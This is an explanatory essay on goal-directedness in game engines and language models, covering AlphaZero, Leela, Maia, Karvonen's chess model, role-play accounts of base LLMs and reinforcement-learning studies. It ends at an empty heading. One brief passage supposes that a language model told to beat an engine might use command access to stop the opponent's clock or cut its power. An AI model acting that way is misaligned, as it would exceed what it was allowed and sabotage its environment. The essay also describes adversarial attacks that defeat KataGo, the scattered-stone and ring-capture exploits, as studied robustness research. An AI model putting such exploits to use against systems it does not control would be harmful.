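### What the goal of winning predicts

"Win" is shorthand for "get the highest expected result". An engine that scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 will choose a certain draw over a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, which is worth −0.2. The rules of chess and this scoring fit on a few pages, and they let us predict an engine's behaviour in an enormous number of positions that nobody has ever seen.

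Some of these predictions require no skill at the game. If a chess engine can force checkmate within a few moves, it will do so, even if it has to sacrifice its queen. The sacrifice shows that the engine's pieces are a means to winning. An observer who had watched only quiet games might conclude that keeping them was its goal, because its evaluation normally puts a high value on the queen.

In quiet positions it is harder to tell which move serves the goal, but the observer can use a second strong engine to work it out. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and a model of a player who aims to win assigns probability 0.5 to the move the engine plays. Random choice would assign it 1/30. The gain is log 0.5 − log(1/30), or 2.7 nats, and over 40 such moves it is 108 nats. The mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69 nats. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody can calculate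 the exact value of every chess move, but they show how quickly evidence of a goal accumulates in a long game.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet during training it discovered and frequently played each of the twelve chess openings most common among humans. Human players had settled on these openings over centuries of trying to win. AlphaZero had the same goal, so the agreement is unsurprising, but a person reading a list of the network's millions of weights would not have expected it.

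Fischer Random chess is a good test of whether memory explains the engines' success, because it shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements and so makes memorised openings useless. The 4,093 points in Banks's published list come from this game. Reckless had 4,101 and Leela 4,080, a tie within the margins of error. All three engines clearly cope with unfamiliar starting positions.

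An engine also adapts to obstacles. If the opponent blocks an attack, the next search starts from the blocked position, and the engine may switch to the other side of the board or trade pieces into a won endgame. A programmer could also change the line of code that scores stalemate, so that stalemate counts as a win for the side that forces it. The search would then steer toward stalemate whenever it came within reach, although the network's estimates would still be those for ordinary chess. The engine therefore meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

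### Where the aim stops

An engine's options are the legal moves, and its search tree consists of board positions. AlphaZero's inputs and outputs encode only what the rules of the game define. Its network receives no information about who the opponent is, where the computer is or whether anyone is watching.

The engines model even the opponent as a player like themselves. Stockfish assumes the opponent will choose the reply that its own evaluation rates best, and an AlphaZero-style search takes the opponent's likely moves from its own policy network. Neither calculation distinguishes a beginner from a world champion. KataGo has an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move, but Wang and colleagues explain that it only speeds up training and does not affect play.

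Time is a partial exception, because a chess engine usually receives the time left on its clock, and a separate routine decides how long to search. But the search tree contains no move that stops the opponent's clock or cuts the opponent's power supply, so a losing engine will never consider doing either. A language model told to beat an engine may have such options if it can run commands on the computer where the game takes place.

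The search tree also leaves out the engine itself. If checkmate permanently switched off the engine's computer, the engine would deliver checkmate as readily as before. It would do so because shutdown is not among the outcomes it compares, not because it accepts being shut down. Nor does it compare any other consequences off the board, such as prize money or the opponent's feelings.

Chess engines also don't respond intelligently to input that isn't chess. Stockfish 19, for example, prints an error message and terminates when it receives an invalid position. An engine aims strongly at winning from any legal position, but it has no other behaviour for that aim to explain.

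### A general training method and the narrow players it produces

AlphaZero, often cited as an example of general AI, is general as a training method, but each training run produces a specialist in one game. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, with almost the same settings, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours, but they trained a separate copy for each game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

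Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch even for small changes to the rules of chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* examines how chess would play under nine such changes, including a ban on castling and pawns that can move backwards. For each one, they trained AlphaZero for a million steps, with 4,096 positions per step.

The training goal was the same in each variant, but the resulting players changed their moves to make good use of the new rules. In the variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, Black made a knight move that looks like a mistake in ordinary chess, where a pawn could advance two squares and attack two knights at once. Under the variant's rules, the pawn couldn't get there in time. In another variant, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere, White advanced a pawn from b4 to b6 and then to b8, where it became a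 queen.

Humans adapt to such changes much faster. In December 2019 the grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a game without castling, after careers spent on ordinary chess. Even without retraining, though, the engine might still beat both of them if a programmer removed castling from the list of legal moves, because the search would probably correct many of the old network's mistakes. Search couldn't make up for a change from chess to Go, which has a different board and different pieces.

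AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator of the game, whereas its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of what moves lead to. According to Tomašev and colleagues, MuZero matched AlphaZero's level in chess and could also learn Atari video games. The method can therefore be used where nobody can write down the rules, but the breadth is still in the training process rather than in any one trained system.

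Whether AlphaZero counts as broad therefore depends on whether one means the whole training process or the finished player. The training process, with its millions of practice games, can learn to do well in many environments once a programmer has encoded them. The finished player, which is the system people play against, no longer learns and does well in only one environment, so it belongs among narrow systems.

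### The attacks on KataGo

These programs have surprising weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained another Go program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to model KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won over 97% of their games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The attacker was otherwise a very poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

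One attack worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the players then count their territory. The attacker left a few stones scattered in an area that KataGo appeared to own. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker passed too. Under the rules that KataGo had trained with, the area didn't count as KataGo's territory while those stones were still there, so KataGo lost the game.

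In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In the more serious attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to respond to the danger and loses the entire ring in one capture. Human experts learned the attack from the recorded games and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

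KataGo's developer had begun adding such positions to its training by the end of 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently. Every defended program lost to newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable attacks again involved a ring.

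| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve several attackers, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The defences did help against attacks that KataGo had already met. For example, after the training on ring positions, it no longer lost to the original attacker. But the attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race version needed less than 5% of the computation that went into that version. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable today's KataGo is.

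### A gap in skill or a gap in aim?

KataGo might not really be aiming to win, since it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Self-play may have taught it to aim for something that usually accompanies winning, such as positions that look safe, just as a mouse might go to the red lamp because the cheese has always been there. The attacker would then have found positions where KataGo achieves that aim and still loses.

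The effect of extra search is evidence against the view that KataGo was aiming at something other than winning. The attacker's win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions instead of 4,096, with the same network and the same rule for choosing a move. If KataGo had been pursuing another goal, more search should have helped it reach that goal, with no reason for it to win more often. A player who aims to win but misjudges the position should improve with more time to think, as KataGo did.

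Tseng and colleagues also attribute the weakness to what the networks recognise. The networks fail to represent a ring in danger reliably even after many training examples, though amateurs easily learn to spot one. Small changes in the ring's size or the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human, were enough to defeat the networks again. Since the vision transformer failed too, the researchers suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may rarely discover such positions.

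Even here, skill and aim are not perfectly distinct. The search uses the true result only when a sequence of moves reaches the end of the game. In the middle of a game this hardly ever happens, so the search relies on the value network's estimate instead. It is simplest to describe KataGo as aiming to win, with the value network as a fallible guide, but it could also be described as aiming at positions that the network rates highly. The second description predicts KataGo's blunders in the ring games, which the aim of winning alone does not. However, stating it requires specifying the whole network, and it adds nothing near the end of the game, where the true result replaces the estimate.

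The β in maximum entropy goal-directedness reflects both how hard a system tries and how well it succeeds, so a low score toward winning in games against the attacker could mean poor skill or a different goal. An observer has to vary something, such as the amount of search, to find out which.

### Does the goal belong to the designers?

The goal of winning can explain an engine's behaviour even though programmers supplied it, so its origin is no reason to deny that the engine has a goal of its own. Similarly, evolution gave animals their hunger, but an animal's hunger still predicts where it will look for food.

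Knowing the designers' goals would also help little in predicting the moves. Tomašev and colleagues wanted to find rules that make chess more interesting, and Wang and colleagues wanted to expose a weakness in Go programs. Stockfish's volunteers want a strong free engine. In each case the program plays to win. The designers could not have picked the moves themselves, because the programs play far better than they do.

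The objection is right that the people who build and use an engine remain responsible for it, and that an engine has no attachment to its goal. If someone reversed the sign of z and retrained AlphaZero, it would learn to pursue losing as consistently as it now pursues winning, and nothing in the present program would resist the change. Goal-directedness as defined here doesn't require such resistance.

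### Can a system have goals without a picture of the world?

A more radical objection is that an engine cannot have a goal because it doesn't know that there is a world. A person who wants to win at chess knows what a game is, that it will end, and that winning may earn her a prize. The engine only transforms one arrangement of symbols into another, so on this view talk of its goals is a convenient figure of speech.

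Dennett's criterion is that a goal is worth ascribing to a system when it helps predict what the system will do, and engines clearly meet it. Assuming that an engine is trying to win helps predict its play against new opponents and from shuffled starting positions, and even its response to a change in how the rules score stalemate. Without that assumption, an observer would have to run the program or trace millions of weights, which a human can't do by hand. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat adds almost nothing to a description of its switch. Engines don't have goals if having one requires knowing what a game is, but that requirement would make the word "goal" less useful.

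The objection does identify a limit on what we can infer from saying that an engine has a goal. We expect a person who wants to win to object if someone carries off the board, because her goal connects with many other things she knows. An engine's goal gives us no reason to expect this. Arguments that a goal-directed system will resist interruption or acquire resources need the further premise that the system represents interruption and resources and can act on them. An engine can do neither, and more search will make it harder to beat without giving it any options outside the game.

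## Three chess programs with the same skill and different aims

Not every good chess program aims at winning as firmly as an engine does. Comparing an engine with other chess programs helps to separate skill from aim, because the game stays the same and only the way of choosing a move changes. Three kinds of program make a good comparison:

- An engine with search, such as Leela, examines where different moves lead and plays the one that comes out best.
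- A policy network without search processes the position once and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.
- A human-move predictor plays the move that a person would be most likely to make.

Real examples of the three programs differ in strength. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports Lichess ratings between 2,099 and 2,306 for Leela's policy network, depending on the time limit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports over 2,600. The full engine is much stronger, and the best-known programs that predict human moves play like amateurs. But programs with different aims can still be equally skilled, because a programmer can weaken an engine to amateur strength by cutting its search short, and it will still pick the best move it can find.

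Different aims are hard to detect from results when programs are equally skilled. As in the ten-environment example, two chess programs that win equally often from the same positions would have roughly the same maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) toward winning, however they choose their moves. To tell them apart, an observer has to look inside the programs, or change something and see which moves change.

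### What a policy network learns

Leela's policy output, like AlphaZero's, is trained to match how often the search visited each move, not to win. If the search spent 93% of its visits on a knight sacrifice, training pushes that move's probability toward 93%, whoever wins the game. Game results still affect the policy output indirectly, because the value output learns from them and the two outputs share most of the network.

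Matching the search usually means playing well, since the search looks for winning moves. But a network that matched it perfectly would also make its mistakes.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used evaluations from the Stockfish engine to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to play chess without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) credits this approach with grandmaster-level strength, but notes that the aim was to distill a search-based program into a network rather than to make the network as strong as possible. A program can evidently keep much of an engine's skill without the step that compares outcomes and picks the best one, unless the network has learned to do something similar internally.

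### Look-ahead without search

A policy network might play well just by following rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network also uses look-ahead, meaning information about future moves. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker Leela network doesn't, so simple rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

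Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and updates these lists in 15 layers. The researchers could therefore check whether the network stores information about a future move on the square where that move will end. They used a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it again on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, in which the winning move is no longer so good.
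3. Copy the activations of a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original one.
4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

A large fall means that the square held information the network needed. In the example, h4 was such a square, although no rook had moved there yet. Across all the puzzles, patching the destination square of the player's move after next, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

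Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries this information back to the present move. Attention heads transfer information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often links the square of the later move to the square of the present one. Cutting this link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

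Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that reads a specific fact from the activations. It identified the best move two turns ahead (the player's own move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15%, so the first probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

These results cover only difficult puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to later moves and alternative lines. Cruz found that the network holds information about the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, although a probe could read the seventh only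 weakly. The same attention head mattered for these later moves. Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to the other.

This kind of look-ahead varies a lot with the type of position, such as whether the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. Still, in a single pass, the network does some of what a search does. A reader might naturally conclude that it calculates how to win and then does so.

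### Winning moves that the network gives up

Sandmann and colleagues found many positions where the network finds the winning move but then plays a different one. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the policy output to see which move the network would have chosen at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers kept only puzzles where the network gave each later winning move a probability above 50% after the correct preceding moves.

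In one of these positions, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. At the second-to-last layer, the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 57%. In the final output, that fell to 35.99%, just behind the 36.12% for a pawn move that leaves Black hopelessly lost. Of the 8,648 winning lines, 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68% of the puzzles, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

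Look-ahead still works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves.

In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value output also favours the winning move, giving a higher chance of winning to the position after that move than to the position after the move the network chose. This comparison uses positions that arise only after a move, so it doesn't show that the network detected its mistake while choosing. The value output gives an average winning chance of 22% in the puzzle position and 76% after the winning move. In the queen sacrifice example, it rises from 8% to 99%. The middle layers show that the information is in the network when it chooses a move, but the value output doesn't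 yet reflect it.

The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the winning moves. They measured this preference with the handwritten evaluation from an old version of Stockfish, which has separate terms for king safety and for threats. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network against this preference by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at the second-to-last layer, which reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The steered network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They had chosen the steering strength on a different set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Steering in random directions helped far less.

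The same steering also solved 34% of the puzzles for which no layer had found the answer, so it does more than restore moves that the network had discarded. It makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice. The 71.7% therefore doesn't mean that caution alone explains that share of the failures. Sandmann and colleagues saw the same pattern of lost solutions in several Leela networks, but tested its causes in only one.

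### What search does to these positions

The engine with search recovers almost all of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the same 8,648 puzzles with different search limits. With a limit of one position, the engine plays the network's top move, so its score is zero by definition. The researchers also tested a version whose policy output reads the second-to-last layer.

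| Positions the search may examine | Normal engine plays the winning move | Engine using the second-last layer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because the network still gives the winning move some probability, typically about 16%. The search therefore soon reaches the position after that move, which the value output rates as winning. The engine aims firmly at winning because it suggests moves, evaluates the positions they lead to and chooses between them. The network on its own has no separate step that ensures the move with the better outcome is chosen.

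The network learns to match the search, not to win, but this training target doesn't explain most of its mistakes on these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from the training procedure on each puzzle, and on average it spent 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The network would therefore have been trained towards the winning move if these positions had come up, which they most likely never did. The search favoured another move over a winning solution in only 49 puzzles, and a perfect imitator of the search would get those wrong too. In nearly all the others, the winning move is also the one that matches the search, and the network plays a different move.

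"Prefer safe moves" predicts these failures better than either of those goals, but calling safety the network's real goal would be misleading. The final layer makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions that read their move from different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268 and the second-last layer 1,670. On puzzles the complete network solves, the second-last layer ranks the right move first only 77% of the time. The network's caution is probably a habit that usually helps it win but causes failures in some positions.

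A network can thus compute the means to a goal without reliably acting on them. Look-ahead inside a network is good evidence of a capability, but it doesn't show how strongly the network's behaviour is directed at winning. Inferring a lack of capability from a bad move is just as risky, since the network may well have found a good one.

### Programs that predict human moves

A human-move predictor differs more fundamentally from an engine, because its training favours winning moves only when people play them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, Maia. Maia uses an AlphaZero-style network without search, but it learned from human games on Lichess instead of self-play. Its nine versions cover ratings from about 1,100 to about 1,900, and each was trained on players within a narrow part of that range.

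A weakened engine is a poor substitute for Maia in predicting human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. Stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, including players far weaker than the engine. If weak engines played like weak humans, the shallow versions would have predicted beginners best. A shallow engine and an amateur therefore make different mistakes, even if they win equally often. Maia was much more accurate than Stockfish or Leela, and each version of Maia did best on players near the rating it had trained on.

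Suppose that players rated 1,100 miss a certain checkmate seven times in ten. An engine that overlooks it has made a mistake, and more search will probably correct it. For a version of Maia trained on these players' games, missing the checkmate is the right answer, and more training on similar games would make it miss the checkmate more reliably. That doesn't mean Maia is trying to lose, because in positions where most of these players find a checkmate, Maia should play it.

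Maia's moves tend toward winning because the people it copies play to win, and an observer who measured its MEG toward winning would get a positive score. In that sense it inherits their aim, but the aim explains its moves only indirectly. If the same people began playing to lose and someone retrained Maia on their new games, it would play to lose too, with no change to what the training rewards. "Match the human's move" can't be Maia's goal in an actual game either, because no human is choosing a move for it to match.

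### A chess model that estimates how good the players are

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tests more directly whether a predictor can play better than it does. He trained small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games. He didn't give them the rules or show them a board, but the larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at about 1,300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't just repeating games it had memorized.

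Knowing a player's skill helps predict their next move. A probe trained on the larger model's activations classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model with random weights. Another probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, although the model received only a list of moves.

Karvonen then altered the model's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations raises the estimate, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. He tested both changes over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting.

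| Start of the game | Unaltered model | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is more revealing. After 20 random moves, the record looks like a game between terrible players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games that way. The model then plays badly, as terrible players would. Adding the skill vector raises its score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The vector doesn't make the position easier, and it is the same in every game, so it can't contain information about which move is good. The model must already have been able to find much better moves than it was playing.

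The skill vector doesn't restore the whole score, so part of the fall from 69.6% to 16.7% may come from the strangeness of the positions. The vector adds little in normal games. Karvonen suggests that this is because the average player in the training data, at 1,690 Elo, was already better than the model, which left the model little unused skill. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could play much better than it does in normal games, but it does show that a system can be able to win without trying to. An engine that could play better from a bad position would do so, whereas Karvonen's model plays as well as it predicts the players in the record would play.

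### What would change each program's moves

The three kinds of program behave differently when circumstances change, even if they win equally often. Except for Karvonen's result, the entries in this table are predictions based on how the programs work.

| Change | Engine with search | Policy network alone | Human-move predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer makes stalemate count as a win | Steers toward stalemate when the search can reach it | Plays as before until someone retrains it on new searches | Plays as before until people play differently and someone retrains it on their games |
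| The game begins with terrible moves | Looks for the best move available | Tries to match what a search would choose | May play terribly too, as Karvonen's model did |
| The program gets more time | Usually plays better | Plays the same | Plays the same |

The engine is the most strongly directed at winning, because it compares results at every move and adjusts at once when the scoring changes. The policy network is less strongly directed at winning. Its training ties it closely to that goal, but the habits it learned can stop it from playing a winning move it has found. A human-move predictor is only weakly directed at winning, because how hard it plays for a win depends on whom it is imitating.

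All three programs are narrow. Maia can only choose chess moves, and it belongs in the cell for narrow and weakly goal-directed systems. Karvonen's model belongs there too, even though it was built as a language model. Its vocabulary is only the 32 characters needed to write down a chess game, so, like Stockfish, it can't handle ordinary text.

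## Base language models: broad capability without a stable goal

Karvonen's model could write only chess games because it had learned only from chess games. A base language model learns in the same way from an enormous amount of ordinary text, including textbooks, novels, computer code and arguments between strangers. To predict all this text, it has to predict what people with very different skills and aims would write. It therefore has a broad range of abilities, but its apparent goal changes with the text it is given.

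### How a base model learns and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a document, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(actual next token)

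The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the probability was 0.01.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that 70% of documents with a certain opening continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats. The loss rises to 0.76 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and to 0.69 if it gives each word 50%. A base model therefore does best by giving "no" a probability of 30%, whereas a chess engine would always play the better of two moves.

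To write text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the next token always comes from the document instead, whatever the model predicted.

Given the first half of a proof, a base model will probably continue toward the conclusion. If the first half contains mistakes typical of a struggling student, further mistakes become more likely. Given a villain's speech, the model adds more threats, and a page later it may have the hero defeat the villain, because many stories end that way. Given a quarrel on an internet forum, it can write the next angry reply and then a counterattack. An observer who saw only the proof might conclude that the model aims at valid reasoning, while one who saw only the villain's speech might conclude that it aims to gain power. The quarrel contains two conflicting aims.

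The same mechanism makes base models useful for a wide range of tasks. If a prompt contains several English sentences with French translations and then one English sentence alone, the most likely continuation is its French translation, so the model can translate the sentence without being retrained.

### Characters with goals inside a model without one

One popular account attributes goals to the characters in the text rather than to the model that produces it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the model, together with the sampling loop, a simulator, and call the characters simulacra. A villain has a goal in the sense that his lines fit someone who wants power. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that no hidden agent plays all the characters for its own purposes.

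They compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on a complete character in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and finally asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start. It could do so if it had somewhere to write the object down.

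Characters work in a similar way. When a story begins with a stranger who smiles and holds out a key, the stranger could turn out to be a rescuer or a kidnapper. Each new sentence makes some possibilities less likely, and the stranger's goal becomes definite only as the story continues.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains why training on prediction should produce this behaviour. People's beliefs and desires shape what they write, so a model that infers them from the beginning of a document can better predict the rest. For example, an author who has claimed that rutabagas are sentient will probably defend the claim, so a model has to predict that defence even though the claim is false and hardly anyone makes it.

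Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions by one author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The articles don't label the author's type. A small language model trained on them generated articles in roughly the right proportions, with 31% consistent with type A, 33% with type B and 36% only with type O. A probe of the model's activations halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's internal state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time.

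This model does not represent one consistent set of facts about its invented world, since one article can contradict the next. Within an article, however, it tracks the author's beliefs and uses them to choose the next proposition. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent, but that it can act like a particular author when it is in the right state.

The encyclopedia example involves beliefs but no desires. A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas also discusses, comes a little closer to goals. They trained a language model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to encode whether the reviewer liked the product, with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit to a high or low value made the model write favourable or hostile reviews. The unit tracks what a reviewer intends to express, which is much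 less than a plan to achieve something. Andreas's examples of people with plans and motives come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained further after text prediction, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

Andreas would grant simulated agents beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner has them, while Shanahan and colleagues think a character can only appear to have them. This difference matters little by Dennett's standard. Ascribing a desire for revenge to the villain helps predict his next speech, but ascribing it to the model doesn't help predict what it will write when the next prompt is a recipe.

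### Newer evidence for the role-play account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate diverse characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a base model should already be able to simulate a rough version of the Assistant.

Measurements inside the networks support this prediction. A persona vector works like Karvonen's skill vector, but strengthens or weakens a character trait in the text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports such vectors for four traits within the first 0.22% of the open language model OLMo-3's text-prediction training. These early vectors still largely worked to steer the finished, instruction-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotions from base models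 as accurately as from instruction-trained ones.

These results show that training on text alone produces usable representations of traits and emotions, but not that the model simulates whole people, because any network that predicted emotional writing well would need some representation of emotion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still treats the simulation of personas as a hypothesis. It defines a persona as the characteristics, including consistent values, that must persist across one speaker's documents. By that definition, a base model can imitate many personas but has none of its own, since the values in its text change from one document to the next.

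### Problems that a base model can solve but usually doesn't

If a base model only produces what fits the text, it should have skills that it often doesn't use. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from mathematics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes solutions with correct answers more likely.

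The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. This separates what a model can do from what it does reliably. For instance, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The mathematics tests covered base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six main benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but when given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

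Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on a separate benchmark, MATH500.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
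| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The base model got a correct answer to 69% of the Omni-MATH test problems at least once in 256 attempts, but solved only 10% with a single attempt. Training nearly tripled the single-attempt rate and slightly lowered the 256-attempt rate. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. A version with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

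Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the experiments allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a program that picked numbers at random would find the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest remaining AIME24 problems it had answered. Of these seven problems, they set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one correct line of reasoning for five of the other six.

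Even a solution that has been checked can be right partly by luck. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. Its third attempt gives the correct answer, 73, but contains two addition errors. It writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other. The other printed solution is sound.

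Even in the paper's own data, base models do not always overtake their trained versions. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and on MATH500 all six produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On Omni-MATH, three of the six were ahead by less than a point. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would add skills that the base model lacks. Their coding and visual reasoning comparisons start from models that had already been through instruction training or similar tuning, so only the mathematics results concern base models directly.

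The gain with a single attempt matters more to the question of aim than the small differences with 256 attempts. The single-attempt score on MATH500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 training steps, although those problems weren't in the training set. The model probably had most of the skill already and training made it use that skill more often, since 150 steps is little time to learn so much mathematics.

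A low first-attempt score could still mean that the base model was trying to solve the problem and often failed. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Some attempts therefore failed because the response wasn't a usable answer, regardless of the model's mathematical ability, but we can't tell from the results how many. Karvonen's skill vector is cleaner evidence of unused ability, because it improved play without retraining.

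### What MEG shows about text

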